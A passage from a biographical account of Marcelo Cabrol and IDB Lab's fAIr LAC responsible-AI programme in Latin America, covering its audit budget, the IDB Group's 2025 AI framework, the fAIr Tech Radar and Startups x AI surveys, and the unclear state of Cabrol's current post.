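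The audits would bring fAIr LAC closer to the independent certification that Cabrol and his co-authors had proposed in 2020, but the budget was small for the number of companies. Early Warning System's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* dates the grant decision to 9 September 2024 and puts the total cost at $3.2 million, with the IDB side paying $1.7 million. That comes to about $2,600 per company, which might cover some training and a self-assessment but probably not a serious audit. The stated objective was to make companies more competitive, and Adigital exists to help digital business grow, so there was little reason to tell a company to drop a product. IDB Lab's summary names no staff, and nothing else connects Cabrol personally with the programme.

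In the IDB Group's AI framework of January 2025, Vargas and colleagues listed Cabrol alphabetically among the 25 team members who worked under its two leaders, Vargas and Muente Kunigami. The list does not describe individual contributions, so he may have drafted a chapter or only attended a few meetings.

The framework has three pillars: institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people. Vargas and colleagues divided the dangers of AI into "point risks", which come from a single system, and "systemic risks", which come from many people and organisations adopting the technology. A biased program for screening job applicants is a point risk. They listed manipulation of the public, concentration of market power and growing inequality as systemic risks. Cabrol and his co-authors had raised some of these in 2020.

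The team still pressed for fast adoption and said that putting the right policies in place was urgent. But nine of the Bank's 26 borrowing countries had no law protecting personal data, and some of the other 17 had not fully ratified theirs or had no authority to enforce it. Even if a ministry in one of these countries followed all of fAIr LAC's advice, citizens would have little recourse if it misused their records.

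Vargas and colleagues also decided that fAIr LAC+, which had begun in one department, should coordinate AI work across the whole IDB Group. This moved the centre of the work further from the department that Cabrol had once managed.

### The fAIr Tech Radar

Cabrol's clearest personal contribution in these years is the foreword to *fAIr Tech Radar* (Cruz, Mora and colleagues, 2025), though he is not one of the study's six authors. *fAIr Tech Radar* measured how responsibly companies in the region were using AI. IDB Lab produced it with the technology company NTT DATA and the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, and IDB Lab's *Publications* page lists the publication date as 25 November 2025.

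In the foreword, he described AI as a fundamental change in "the way we produce, decide, create, and interact". He wrote that it could make small companies more productive, but that careless adoption in such an unequal region could create new forms of exclusion. He hoped that governments, investors and development agencies would use the results to target their programmes better. He and his co-authors had also raised concerns about inequality in their 2020 note, but mainly for people who depend on public services rather than for competing firms.

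Cruz and colleagues surveyed 75 companies in nine countries and scored each from 1 to 5 on the maturity of its AI use. The average was 2.9. Companies scored highest on the technical solution (3.1) and lowest on its effects on society (2.5), which suggests that they had learned to use the technology faster than to govern it. Medium-sized and large companies scored 3.2 and 3.3. Micro and small businesses scored 2.5, which Cruz and colleagues attributed to a lack of formal safeguards, and the biggest corporations scored 2.6, which they attributed to bureaucracy.

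The results are only suggestive, because about eight companies per country is too few to measure a region. The scores also rely on the companies' own answers, a weakness shared by fAIr LAC's self-assessments.

The initiative's next study, *Startups x AI* (Stubrin, Asinsten and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness. It surveyed 107 start-ups in 14 countries and found that 85 per cent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But the study targeted start-ups that already used AI in some form, so the figure does not show what share of all start-ups use generative AI. A more useful finding is that only 12 per cent thought the available tools fully met their needs. The researchers thanked César Rosales of fAIr LAC and Fernando Vargas for close collaboration, and did not mention Cabrol.

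### His present position

Cabrol signed the *fAIr Tech Radar* foreword as Chief Strategy Officer of IDB Lab, his latest dated title and a newer one than most of his profiles give. His author note on the IDB's blogs still lists him as chief of the Scalability, Knowledge and Impact division. So does the World Economic Forum's *Marcelo Cabrol*, which also describes him as "currently" managing experts in education, health and labour markets, the job he left in 2021. Both profiles are undated, and the second plainly mixes two periods.

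Yuri Soares, a former adviser in the Bank's evaluation office, had probably taken over the division well before the foreword appeared. Impact Europe's *Yuri Soarez*, a profile that misspells his name and was online by April 2024, describes him as chief of IDB Lab's Strategy and Impact Unit, responsible for corporate strategy and measuring results. The credits of the IDB Group's 2025 impact report, which the Caribbean Studies Association reproduced, list him among the leaders of the offices that prepared it, including IDB Lab's "Strategy, Knowledge, and Impact Division". The IDB Group's *Informe de Impacto 2026*, published in July 2026, lists him again, with "Scalability" back in place of "Strategy" in the division's name. These names appear to refer to the same unit, though the Bank has not explained the changes.

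The 2026 report does not list Cabrol in its acknowledgements, but this is weak evidence that he has left. Soares already had the same credit in 2025, some months before Cabrol signed as Chief Strategy Officer, so the two men evidently held different posts at IDB Lab at the same time. It is unclear how they divided the work on strategy.

By December 2025 the IDB Group had announced Graham Macmillan, then president of the Visa Foundation, as IDB Lab's new general manager. New heads often rearrange senior posts, and no dated statement shows whether Cabrol kept his, changed it or retired, so his position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.
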